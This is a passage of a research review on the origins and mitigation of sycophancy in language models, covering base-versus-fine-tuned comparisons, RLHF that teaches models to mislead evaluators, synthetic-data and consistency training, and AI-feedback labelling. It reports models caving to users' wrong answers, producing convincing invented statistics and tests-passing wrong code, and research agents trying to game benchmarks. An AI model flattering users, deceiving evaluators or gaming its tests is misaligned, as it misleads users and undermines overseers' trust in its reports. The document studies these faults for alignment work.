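Suppose a base model gives the correct answer a probability of 60% and a wrong answer 20%. The gap between their natural log probabilities is 1.1, so a suggestion that shifts the gap by 1.5 toward the wrong answer flips the model's choice. After fine-tuning, the probabilities are 95% and 1%, and the gap is 4.6. Even if the same suggestion now shifts the gap by 3, the correct answer stays ahead. The suggestion moves the fine-tuned model twice as far, but a researcher who counted only flips would conclude that fine-tuning had made it less sycophantic.

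This is close to what Yao and colleagues found. Fine-tuning multiplied the typical lead of a model's top answer by about 2 to 20. Accuracy mostly changed by a few percentage points, though it rose by up to 17 on one of the four datasets. Fine-tuned models often changed their answers less often than their base models did, even though the suggestions pushed them at least as strongly. A larger lead also makes a model less likely to correct a wrong answer when the user is right.

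Every base model already moved towards suggestions in the prompt and gave some sources more weight than others. For example, a professor's claim had more effect than one from a stranger who was usually wrong. Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons on each of four datasets, testing each fine-tuned model and its base model. In 196 of 200 cases, both models gave more weight to the same kind of suggestion, and Yao and colleagues concluded that deference to claims in the prompt comes from pretraining.

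But much of this deference comes from seeing the letter at all. Merely stating that B was one of the options produced between half and all of the shift toward B that occurred when a professor said B was correct. Beyond the effect of mentioning the letter, the user's opinion multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by about 2.7 in the base models and by roughly 7 to 55 in the final versions of OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. In the models built on Llama-3.1, this added effect changed little. So the tendency starts in pretraining, but some developers' fine-tuning makes it much stronger.

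Yao and colleagues found a different pattern when the user objected after the model had answered, saying "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" without giving a reason or naming an alternative. They divided the questions into five groups by how firmly the model held its answer. Base models mostly kept their correct answers and almost never gave up the ones they held most firmly. Released models gave up more than half of their loosely held correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their most firmly held ones. This comparison excludes the OLMo-2 base model, which stopped answering with a letter after the objection.

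Naming an alternative had an even stronger effect. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", fine-tuned models switched to the suggested wrong answer on 61–100% of questions, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence came before the question. Most of them switched nearly as often when they were confident in their answer as when they were uncertain. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that treated the reply as evidence would switch less often when it was more confident. Qwen2.5's released model did become much less likely to switch as its confidence rose, and on its most confident answers it switched less often than its base model. The Llama-3.1 base model switched about half the time regardless of its confidence, so base models don't always resist pressure in conversation.

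The models already gave in to bare objections after supervised fine-tuning, before they had learned from any preference comparisons. Preference training then reduced this behavior in the Tülu-3 family but increased it in OLMo-2. Replacing the human raters would therefore not remove the part that comes from supervised fine-tuning, unless the new reward corrected it.

Other studies reach different conclusions about where sycophancy originates. Yao and colleagues report that *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi and colleagues, 2026) found that small base models abandoned their answers about half the time when challenged without any argument. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank and colleagues, 2026) found that this behaviour grew mainly during preference training. The studies may disagree partly because they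 use different methods to get a base model to hold a conversation. Yao and colleagues also studied only short multiple-choice exchanges, in which the models didn't reason before answering.

### When raters reward convincing mistakes

A rater who doesn't want the model to agree with them can still reward a wrong answer that looks right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training makes such answers more common. They asked people to judge answers from the same model before and after reinforcement learning, then compared those judgements with the correct ones.

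In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B with two reward models, one that had learned from human judgements of such arguments and one that had learned from general preferences in Chatbot Arena. Then 35 evaluators, mostly self-described teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, and earned more when they were right.

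The other task was to write a program. A program automatically earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. Ten students with Python experience then had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests.

Training made the evaluators more likely to approve the model's work, by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, but barely improved its correctness. To check whether mistakes had become more convincing, the researchers looked at questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

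| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Carelessness doesn't explain the change. The evaluators used the full three minutes for question answering before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. The model's arguments for wrong answers, which had often contradicted themselves, became more consistent after training, and invented statistics or selective quotations made them more persuasive. Its incorrect programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

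This shows that raters can cause a problem related to sycophancy even without preferring flattery. It isn't sycophancy in the sense of agreeing with a user, because the evaluators hadn't stated a view for the model to adopt. Removing people from the training loop isn't enough to prevent this problem. The programming reward used no human labels during training, but it reproduced the shortcuts people take and led to similar results.

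When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded actual correctness, the models became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often. They could do this because both tasks had known answers. A model judge without an answer key might have blind spots of its own. The study also covered only two tasks and gave evaluators little time, and more time or expertise might have kept them from being misled.

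### From labels to causes

An audit can show that a dataset rewards inappropriate agreement, and on which kinds of claim. This helps in deciding which labels to recheck, but it doesn't show how much sycophancy a model would learn from them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on the preference labels they audited. The gaps they report measure how often the more agreeable answer wins, while the amplification theorems depend on how lopsided the choices are.

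An audit also covers only the answers that raters saw. Wen and colleagues found that a model's mistakes can become more convincing as it trains, so raters who reject clumsy endorsements of the Great Wall legend today might accept a better-argued version later. An audit that finds no problems in an old dataset therefore doesn't guarantee that the same raters would judge a newly optimised model's answers well.

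Comparing checkpoints shows when a behaviour appears, but not why. Developers change many things during supervised fine-tuning, and Yao and colleagues say they can't identify which change made models give in to objections. Human preferences could also play an indirect part at that stage, because developers now often train on answers written by other models, which may have learned to give in from human feedback.

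In their review *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identify five main ways of measuring sycophancy and object that current research doesn't examine how people perceive the replies. Similar behaviour may also have several mechanisms. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) compared three proposed modes of sycophancy that produced very similar text. A classifier given only the text identified the mode with 57.8% accuracy, but the modes were perfectly separable in the model's internal activations from layer 14 onward. If deferring to a suggestion and giving in to an objection also work differently inside the model, changing the rater could reduce one without affecting the other.

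Experiments that change only the reward provide stronger evidence about cause. In two such experiments, Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness, and Sharma and colleagues added a request for truth to the reward model's input. Both changes helped, so the reward matters, but neither experiment measured how much of an assistant's sycophancy comes from human labels. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same comparisons, with the labels that favour false claims corrected for only one copy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did run a paired experiment with a model as the judge, and found that changing only the rubric changed how often the trained model agreed inappropriately.

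## Experiments that fine-tune on synthetic examples

Developers can try to reduce a model's sycophancy without consulting raters by fine-tuning it on examples in which the right answer doesn't depend on what the user thinks. A simple program can produce these examples, or the model can write the answers itself. Experiments since 2023 show that this reduces sycophancy on tests that resemble the training data. There is less evidence about open conversation, and some versions seem to make models dismiss users who are right.

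### Templated examples with a random opinion

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, studied Google's PaLM models, which have 8 to 540 billion parameters, and Flan-PaLM, the same models after instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions). They used Perez and colleagues' opinion questions on politics, philosophy and language research. Instruction tuning made the smallest model repeat the user's opinion 26% more often. No raters compared answers during that training, so the added sycophancy can't have come from preference labels.

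"Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models" uses 17 public text classification datasets to make examples that train a model not to simply agree with the user. One dataset might label the sentence "this movie is great" as positive sentiment. A program turns that label into a true claim, that the sentence is positive, or a false one, that it is not. It then inserts the claim into a fixed template in which a linguistics professor with a random name, age and university agrees or disagrees with the claim and asks whether the model agrees. The program chooses the professor's opinion at random, so a model that always agrees with the professor is right only half the time and has to judge the claim itself to do better.

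These examples are synthetic only in that a program assembled them. The answers came from the datasets' existing labels, many of which people produced, and no chatbot wrote any of the text.

A model can't learn that the truth is independent of the user's opinion if it can't tell whether a claim is true. To such a model, the correct answer seems to match the user's opinion at random. Wei and colleagues therefore removed the opinions from 100,000 examples, asked each model about the bare claims, and dropped the examples it got wrong, so each model had its own training set. The researchers mixed these examples with ordinary instruction-tuning data at a ratio of five to one and trained for 1,000 steps. Training took 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model and six hours on 512 chips for the largest.

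After training, the models matched the user's view on opinion questions 4.7% to 10.0% less often. The training thus transferred modestly to questions with no definite answer, even though every claim in the training data had one.

The second test used 2,500 obviously wrong sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When the user gave no opinion, all but the smallest model rejected nearly all of the sums, but they tended to accept them when the user was described as a professor of mathematics who agreed with them. After fine-tuning, the larger models rejected almost every sum whether or not the user agreed with it, even though the training data contained no mathematics.

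The smallest model instead began to agree with every false sum. Its accuracy on the original claims was close to chance, so the filter had probably kept examples it had guessed correctly by luck. The filter also mattered for larger models. The 62-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM was close to perfect on the sums with the filter but behaved erratically without it.

General ability hardly changed. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, changed by −1.6 to +0.6 points. Another 1,000 steps of ordinary instruction tuning changed them by as much as −3.6 points, so Wei and colleagues saw no sign of a meaningful loss. Beyond about 1,000 steps, however, the models slowly became more sycophantic again on the opinion questions.

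The sums are a flawed test because a model that disagreed with everything would get a perfect score. Wei and colleagues considered adding correct sums, but the models couldn't reliably recognise those even without a user's opinion. The training template also resembled the prompts for the sums and the questions about language research, the two tests where sycophancy decreased most. It decreased less on the politics and philosophy questions, whose prompts looked different.

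Google has since replaced PaLM, and Wei and colleagues found no significant sycophancy in preliminary checks of the 2023 versions of ChatGPT and Bard, so their results are weak evidence about current assistants. Later researchers also separated the truth from the user's opinion, but they changed where the correct answers come from and tested a wider range of behaviour.

### Training a model to match its own answers

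Consistency training does without the answer key. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, start from the observation that a sycophantic model often answers correctly when nobody has offered an opinion. They record that answer and train the model to give it when the user prefers something else. In their format, a training pair about the Great Wall would look like this:

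| Part of the example | Text |
|---|---|
| Clean prompt | Could an astronaut on the Moon see the Great Wall of China? (A) Yes (B) No |
| Wrapped prompt | I like answer A, but what do you think? Could an astronaut on the Moon see the Great Wall of China? (A) Yes (B) No |
| Target for the wrapped prompt | Whatever the model answered to the clean prompt, here B |

The output-based version, which Chua and colleagues introduced as bias-augmented consistency training, is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with an unusual source of targets. The model before training, with weights $\theta_{\text{init}}$, writes an answer $y$ to the clean prompt. Training then minimises

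$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta\big(y_t \mid x_{\text{wrapped}},\, y_{<t}\big), \qquad y \sim p_{\theta_{\text{init}}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

where $y_t$ is the answer's token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. The loss is low when the model finds its own earlier answer likely despite the added opinion.

The activation-based version works on activations, the numbers a network computes internally while processing a prompt. Irpan and colleagues first checked that these affected the model's answers. While Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, processed a wrapped prompt, they replaced its activations with the ones it had produced for the clean prompt. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the replacement. Replacing the activations at a single layer raised the rate only to 65%.

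They then trained models to produce the clean activations without this help, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\| h_{\theta,t,l}(x_{\text{wrapped}}) - h_{\theta_{\text{init}},t,l}(x_{\text{clean}}) \big\|^2\Big]$$

Here $h$ is the activation at position $t$ and layer $l$. The clean activations come from the original weights and stay fixed, and the loss doesn't use an answer. Training at every position was unstable, so the loss covers only the identical text at the end of the two prompts, which in the example above is the question and its options.

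The training questions came from three multiple-choice datasets and the test questions from MMLU, with a user who suggested a wrong option. One comparison method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The answer to the clean prompt was the better one, and the answer to the wrapped prompt was the worse one. The other method was supervised fine-tuning on stale targets, which GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, wrote for an earlier study. The first number in each table cell is how often the model avoided the user's wrong answer, and the second is its accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions, both in per cent.

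| Model | Before training | Output-based | Activation-based | DPO | Stale targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.7 / 61.6 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 72.0 / 60.9 | 61.8 / 52.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 80.0 / 78.7 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 70.3 / 77.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 74.0 / 66.0 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 64.0 / 65.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 79.5 / 82.3 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 73.0 / 79.7 |
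| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 89.2 / 89.1 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 73.0 / 89.6 | 81.4 / 66.4 |

Both versions of consistency training improved the Gemma models by roughly 10 to 15 points, and accuracy mostly held steady or rose slightly. The gains were much smaller for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest model tested: about three points from the output-based version and less than one from the activation-based version, which is within the margin of error. Both versions also slightly reduced Gemini's accuracy. Gemini had less room to improve, but these results don't suggest that consistency training would greatly improve a current assistant.

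Stale targets hurt Gemini the most. Its accuracy fell by 24 points, and it chose the user's wrong answer more often than before. Irpan and colleagues attribute this to GPT-3.5 being a weaker model whose answers no longer met current standards. The age of the answers alone may not be the problem. In a parallel experiment on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals), they trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is only one generation older. In that experiment, stale answers were sometimes better than fresh ones, although they led to slightly lower accuracy on MMLU.

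### Rejecting users who are right

In the consistency training data, the user always prefers a wrong option, so a model could learn to avoid whatever the user suggests instead of ignoring the suggestion. Such a model would get the Great Wall question right when the user prefers "Yes" and wrong when the user prefers "No". Wei and colleagues' data discourages this shortcut, because their professor is right half the time. The test by Irpan and colleagues can't detect it, because its users are always wrong too, and the ordinary MMLU questions contain no user opinion.

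There is some evidence that models fine-tuned to avoid sycophancy also reject correct suggestions. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested models on 1,000 questions they had answered incorrectly, with a user hesitantly suggesting the correct answer. Models fine-tuned on an anti-sycophancy dataset accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections. Llama 2 accepted 75.2% with step-by-step reasoning alone, but that did little to protect it from wrong suggestions. Models trained with the paper's reinforcement learning method accepted 64.8% to 79.6% and also resisted wrong suggestions well.

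A low acceptance rate isn't always a fault, because the user in this test gives no reason, admits to being unsure, and offers the model no other evidence of being right. The important measure is how much more often the model accepts correct suggestions than wrong ones. A model that accepts 45% of correct suggestions and 5% of wrong ones is using its own knowledge well, while one that accepts 75% of correct suggestions and 70% of wrong ones is mostly agreeing with whatever the user suggests.

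In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that agreeing with a mistaken user is one case of a generally useful ability to revise an answer when new information appears in the conversation. The difficulty, they argue, therefore has a more basic cause than unbalanced data. They measured how often models adopted a position that contradicted their original answer when either the user or a source described as trustworthy endorsed it. For half the questions, the original answer was wrong and the new position was right.

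Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's position less often than Claude Sonnet 5 (21% vs. 78%), but it also followed the trustworthy source less often (27% vs. 98%). Instructions against sycophancy mentioned only the user, yet they also made models follow reliable sources less often. The drop in agreement with the user and the drop in agreement with reliable sources were closely correlated (0.87 for frontier models).

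Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested prompts and direct changes to a model's internals, not fine-tuning on synthetic examples. But if their account is right, fine-tuning carries the same risk, and a training set should contain textbooks and experts worth believing as well as users who are wrong. Some recent datasets include more than one kind of case. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), a study of models that listen to speech, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to help build 5,000 training examples, whereas the 2023 experiment made its data without a chatbot. Three-quarters of the examples were about users who mislead a model that had the right answer, and the rest targeted the opposite behaviour.

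### From multiple choice to conversation

People rarely ask an assistant multiple-choice questions. In ordinary use, sycophancy is more likely to mean praising a weak essay, supporting one side of a quarrel, or backing down when the user objects. Training on multiple-choice questions might not affect these behaviors, especially if they work differently inside the model, as Jain and colleagues' results suggest. Neither Wei and colleagues nor Irpan and colleagues tested whether models give in when users object to an answer, although Yao and colleagues found fine-tuned models especially likely to do so.

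A few later studies tested more open-ended formats. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) reports that adjusting a small number of selected neurons in two Gemma 2 models made them less sycophantic, both on an open-ended test and on the opinion questions from Perez and colleagues. The method used very little data.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran a broader test in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 propose training methods, try them on small open models and refine the ones that worked. The agents worked on ten faults, including sycophancy, for which they used a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters. A monitor rejected any method that trained on answers from a stronger model or on test questions.

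For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods built on Wei and colleagues' approach by training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. In one representative proposal, the model answers a question and a program adds a scripted objection such as "are you sure?". The same model then writes two continuations, one where it is told to hold its position and one where it is told to give in, and DPO trains it to prefer the first. This requires no human writing or comparisons, but if the first answer is wrong and isn't filtered out, the model learns to defend a mistake.

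The agents tried to improve three sycophancy scores at once. Two came from Sharma and colleagues' tests of factual answers and of feedback on users' work, and the third measured whether the model sided with people describing their personal conflicts. For each test, the measure of progress was the share of the gap to a perfect score that training closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{score before}}$$

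The overall result was the geometric mean of the three shares, which is zero if any test fails to improve. In two runs of the complete system, the agents reached 23.3% and 29.4% on sycophancy. These results show clear progress on flattery and advice as well as facts, though most of the gap remained. The agents optimised for all three tests, so the results aren't evidence that factual training transfers to flattery.

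Other tests in the study do give evidence about transfer. One used a benchmark the agents never saw, in which a user keeps pressing a false assumption over several turns. The best method beat the untrained model on this benchmark, as the best methods did for all ten faults. The selected method also worked on a larger model. The researchers also ran audits with Petri, a tool in which one model invents a scenario and converses with the model under test, and a judge then scores the worst behaviour. Most methods reduced the targeted fault in these audits too.

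But higher benchmark scores didn't reliably mean better audit results. In a separate run, the agents could train only methods that another model rated as sufficiently novel. The winning sycophancy method scored higher on the three benchmarks than the one from the ordinary run, but it did worse in the Petri audits, where it was only slightly better than the untrained model. Experiments on other faults also showed that improvements can be narrow. When the agents worked on a single test of whether a model follows instructions hidden in its data, they closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two similar tests, the gap widened by 11.9% and narrowed by 2.0%. A dataset built around one multiple-choice format could easily lead to similarly narrow improvements.

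The agents sometimes tried to get around this difficult problem by imitating the test. One planned to copy the way the sycophancy benchmark embeds a wrong belief in a question, and to defend this as a generic form of pressure. Chen and colleagues identified cheating in 2.4% of all trajectories, and none of the methods they reported came from those attempts. All ten selected methods also lowered scores for following precise instructions, a measure of general ability, although each drop was within the margin of error.

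### Faults in the model that writes the data

Consistency training relies on the model behaving well when the prompt contains no opinion. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested it on models with a known fault. They fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in one of four ways, then applied seven methods that train a model to agree with itself, including both versions of consistency training that Irpan and colleagues used.

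The training examples meant to create sycophantic models were problems about greatest common divisors in which the user always proposed the correct answer and the model always confirmed it. Some models learned to confirm wrong answers too. All seven consistency methods increased this sycophancy more often than they reduced it, with reductions in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. The same methods usually reduced other faults, such as a learned tendency to exploit flaws in how a task is scored.

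Africa and Mani suggest that self-agreement weakens erratic faults and strengthens stable ones. Methods that sample several answers and train on the highest-scoring one behave like best-of-N sampling with a reward model, in that they increase sycophancy if higher-scoring answers are more often sycophantic. A model that is confident in flattering answers will therefore tend to select them when it uses its own confidence as the score.

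This is consistent with the results on Gemma and Gemini, because Africa and Mani deliberately produced models with a strong, narrow habit, while Irpan and colleagues started with ordinary assistants that usually answered well when the prompt contained no opinion. Together, the two studies suggest checking a model's clean answers before training on them. Irpan and colleagues similarly warn that the method could make a model consistently unsafe.

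A separate teacher model that writes the target answers can also pass on its mistakes and habits along with its knowledge. The stale targets from GPT-3.5 lowered Gemini's accuracy in this way. They also increased sycophancy in Gemini, but reduced it in three of the four Gemma models and made no difference in the other. Developers can lower the risk of passing on sycophancy by leaving the user's opinion out of the question they give the teacher. This wouldn't help with feedback on a poem if the teacher praises every poem. Wei and colleagues' templates avoid the problem because no teacher writes the answers, but they can still reproduce errors in the original datasets.

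### What people still supply

Synthetic examples mostly save people the work of writing and comparing answers. Someone still has to decide which influences the model should ignore. This is easy for multiple-choice questions about facts, such as the width of the Great Wall, because the user's preference doesn't affect the correct answer. It is harder for requests for advice, because the user's wishes are often relevant and a model trained to ignore them would give worse advice.

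People also provide answer keys. Wei and colleagues took theirs from labelled datasets, and Irpan and colleagues needed to know which options were wrong to have a user suggest one. People had to choose the clean prompts, design the added text and set the filtering rules too. In the study with automated researchers, people chose the benchmarks and inspected roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses for each before including it. These jobs are much smaller than labelling a preference dataset, but mistakes in them affect every later step.

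One experiment by Chen and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much human feedback synthetic data could replace. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, to reduce all ten faults together. The best dataset had about 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public data. It brought the model to 65% on the combined Petri score, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. Meta, by contrast, used more than 1.4 million human comparisons to train Llama 2-Chat.

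The comparison makes the small dataset look somewhat better than it should. Llama 2's developers used their preference comparisons to shape the assistant's general behaviour, while the 2,400 examples targeted ten known faults, and the agents selected them using the same kind of audit that produced the final score. The early version of Opus had also already received some supervised training on alignment-related data.

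Model-generated answers can also depend on earlier human feedback. When Gemini 2.5 Flash writes its own targets, they reflect its earlier training, including training on human preferences. The same is true when an assistant critiques and revises its own drafts to make training data. Consistency training can make good behaviour more robust, as Irpan and colleagues say, but it doesn't teach new good behaviour. So it reduces the need for new human labels only where earlier training already lets the model produce a good answer to copy.

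## Replacing human preference labels with a model's labels

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a model to judge which of two answers is better. Unlike fine-tuning on synthetic examples, it doesn't need a good answer for the model to copy, so it can also cover tasks without an answer key, such as essays, advice and refusals. It clearly reduces human labelling. Whether it makes a model less sycophantic depends on which answers the judge rates higher, and few experiments have measured its effect on sycophancy.

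### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wanted an assistant that would handle harmful requests well, without using human labels to identify harmful answers. They replaced those labels with 16 short principles.

The process begins by having an assistant, trained with RLHF only to be helpful, critique and revise its own replies. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. Given a prewritten instruction to identify what is harmful in its reply, the assistant answers that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. It is then instructed to rewrite the reply, and it writes a refusal that gives this reason. Bai and colleagues ran four rounds of critique and revision for each of about 183,000 prompts, drawing a principle at random each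 time. People wrote about 42,000 of the prompts, and a model wrote the rest. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful. With large models, asking for a revision without a critique worked almost as well. A model can apparently improve an answer without reliably explaining what was wrong with it, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on a judge's written explanations.

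Next come the comparisons. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a separate feedback model reads the conversation, one randomly chosen principle and both answers, marked A and B. One principle asks which answer a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The researchers take the probabilities that the feedback model assigns to the letters A and B and rescale them to add up to one. If A gets 0.8, the label is 0.8 instead of a simple win. With $p$ as the label for A, the reward model's training loss is

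$$-\,p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B)$$

This loss is lowest when $\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so for a label of 0.8 the best gap between the scores is 1.39. With a label of exactly 1, training would keep pushing the scores apart. Training therefore depends on the judge's confidence as well as its choice. In Shapira and colleagues' theory, this log-odds gap determines how much training changes the rate of agreement.

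Bai and colleagues found that these graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. When the feedback model reasoned step by step first, its labels were usually close to 0 or 1. They then clamped the labels to between 0.4 and 0.6, which limits the target gap to about 0.41. Without that limit, the trained assistant gave more extreme responses.

The final reward model was trained on 182,831 model-generated harmlessness comparisons and 135,296 human helpfulness comparisons, so people still supplied about 43% of the labels. The assistant that wrote the critiques and the feedback model that reasoned step by step were both helpful RLHF assistants, which had themselves been trained on human helpfulness labels.

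Crowdworkers then compared these assistants with ones trained entirely on human labels. At a given level of helpfulness, they judged the assistants trained with AI feedback to be less harmful. These assistants also explained their refusals instead of evading the question. But the human harmlessness labels were collected earlier, under instructions that probably encouraged workers to reward evasive answers, whereas the evaluators in the new study had instructions to prefer an explanation. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better criteria rather than the change of rater. This is still an advantage of written principles, which developers can change without collecting a new dataset.

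The experiment didn't measure sycophancy, and it kept the human helpfulness labels, which are the labels most likely to affect sycophancy. A user who wants praise for a weak poem is asking for help, so these labels largely determine how the assistant learns to respond. Sharma and colleagues found that labels of this kind slightly favored responses that matched the user's beliefs.

AI feedback also produced a fault that looks a little like flattery. Overtrained assistants added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to their replies to harmful prompts. One did this when asked whether white people were superior to other races. It firmly rejected the idea, but the reassurance had little to do with the question. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

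### Comparing human and model labels on the same tasks

Bai and colleagues mixed human and model labels, so their results don't show how well a model's labels work as a direct substitute. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google tested this in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024). Using existing datasets of paired answers, they trained one reward model on the original human choices and another on a model's choices, then used each to train a small PaLM 2 model. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue.

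Lee and colleagues used the large version of PaLM 2 as the labelling model. Its prompt contained an instruction, sometimes a few worked examples, and the pair of responses to judge. As in Constitutional AI, the label came from the probabilities the model assigned to the two possible verdicts. They also tried asking the model for an explanation, then feeding it back when requesting the verdict.

With the best prompt, the model's labels matched human choices 78.0% of the time on summaries, 69.1% on helpfulness and 72.1% on harmlessness. Human raters agree with one another on the same kind of summary 73–77% of the time. Asking the model for reasoning generally raised agreement, but adding examples often didn't. With eight examples, agreement on summaries fell to 69.8%.

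Language models also tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, the large PaLM 2 model picked the same position both times in 18% of cases, usually the first. The smallest model did so in 56% of cases, usually picking the second. To correct for this, they asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the results. If a judge gives answer A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and 50% when it comes second, the label becomes 70%. Averaging removes a bias that depends on position, but it can't remove a preference for agreement, which affects both orders equally.

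Human evaluators then ranked answers from the trained models without knowing the correct training label for any pair. In the table, SFT means the supervised model before reinforcement learning.

| Comparison | Summarising | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF preferred to SFT | 71% | 63% |
| RLHF preferred to SFT | 73% | 64% |
| RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 52% |
| Direct RLAIF preferred to SFT | 74% | 66% |

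None of the differences between RLAIF and RLHF in the table is statistically significant. For harmless dialogue, evaluators rated each answer separately and judged 88% of the RLAIF model's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the RLHF model and 64% for the model before reinforcement learning. Both methods made summaries longer, and evaluators may prefer longer summaries simply because they are longer. After a correction for length, RLAIF and RLHF still beat the supervised model, but only 59% and 61% of the time.

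The direct variant in the last row skips the reward model. A judge reads each new answer during training and gives it a score from 1 to 10. The reward uses the whole distribution of possible scores:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

where $P(i \mid y,x)$ is the probability the judge assigns to score $i$. Lee and colleagues rescale the result to lie between −1 and 1. A judge that puts 60% on a score of 7 and 40% on an 8 gives 7.4 before rescaling. An ordinary reward model learns from answers written before training and may become unreliable as the policy changes. A judge that reads the new answers doesn't go stale in that way, although the policy can still learn to exploit its errors.

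In this variant, the judge was the same size as the model being trained. Evaluators preferred this variant's summaries 60% of the time over those from ordinary RLAIF with a judge of the same size. On helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, so the improvement didn't come from a more capable teacher.

Lee and colleagues estimated that a model's label cost less than a tenth as much as a human one at 2023 prices. They still used some human labels to choose the model's prompts, comparing its labels with 3,000 to 4,000 human choices per task. But the results are good evidence that a developer can replace most human comparisons on tasks like these and get answers that people like equally well.

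### Why equal win rates say little about sycophancy

If people like being agreed with, they will favour sycophantic answers both when they label training data and when they evaluate the finished model. Suppose a model trained with RLHF endorsed the Great Wall legend half the time, and one trained with RLAIF endorsed it a tenth of the time. Raters who believed the legend, or enjoyed having it endorsed, could rate the RLAIF model no better or even worse. We therefore cannot tell from equal win rates whether RLAIF reduced sycophancy, increased it or left it unchanged.

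Choosing a judge by its agreement with human labels creates a similar problem. On pairs where raters choose the endorsement 73% of the time, a judge that always chose the correction would match only 27% of their choices, so a developer looking for the highest agreement would reject it. But agreement with human labels is an imperfect guide to how useful a reward is. On all three tasks, Lee and colleagues' reward models trained on AI labels predicted held-out human choices less accurately than those trained on human labels, yet the resulting policies did at least as well.

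Testing for sycophancy requires questions with known answers or claims whose validity someone has checked. A search of papers from 2025 onwards found no experiment that trains the same model once with human labels and once with AI labels, then tests both versions for sycophancy in this way. Papadatos and Freedman's results on poems are the closest, but they weren't from a controlled comparison.

### Mixing human and model labels

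Developers can use human and model labels together. In Constitutional AI, models judged harm and people judged helpfulness. Lee and colleagues mixed the two within a single task, training a reward model for summaries on both human and model comparisons. Evaluators preferred the resulting policy to the supervised model 71% of the time, compared with 74% when the reward model was trained on human labels alone. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

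In this experiment, adding model labels to a full set of human labels didn't help. The researchers didn't reduce the human set, so we can't tell how many human labels they could have left out. They suggest two other designs that might work better: using far more model labels than human ones, or training with RLAIF first and collecting human comparisons only on the improved model's answers.

Statistical theory offers some reason to expect that a small sample of human labels can do much to correct for bias in AI labels. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes recent work that combines many biased AI labels with a small amount of good human data, and proves that this can recover human preferences under certain conditions.

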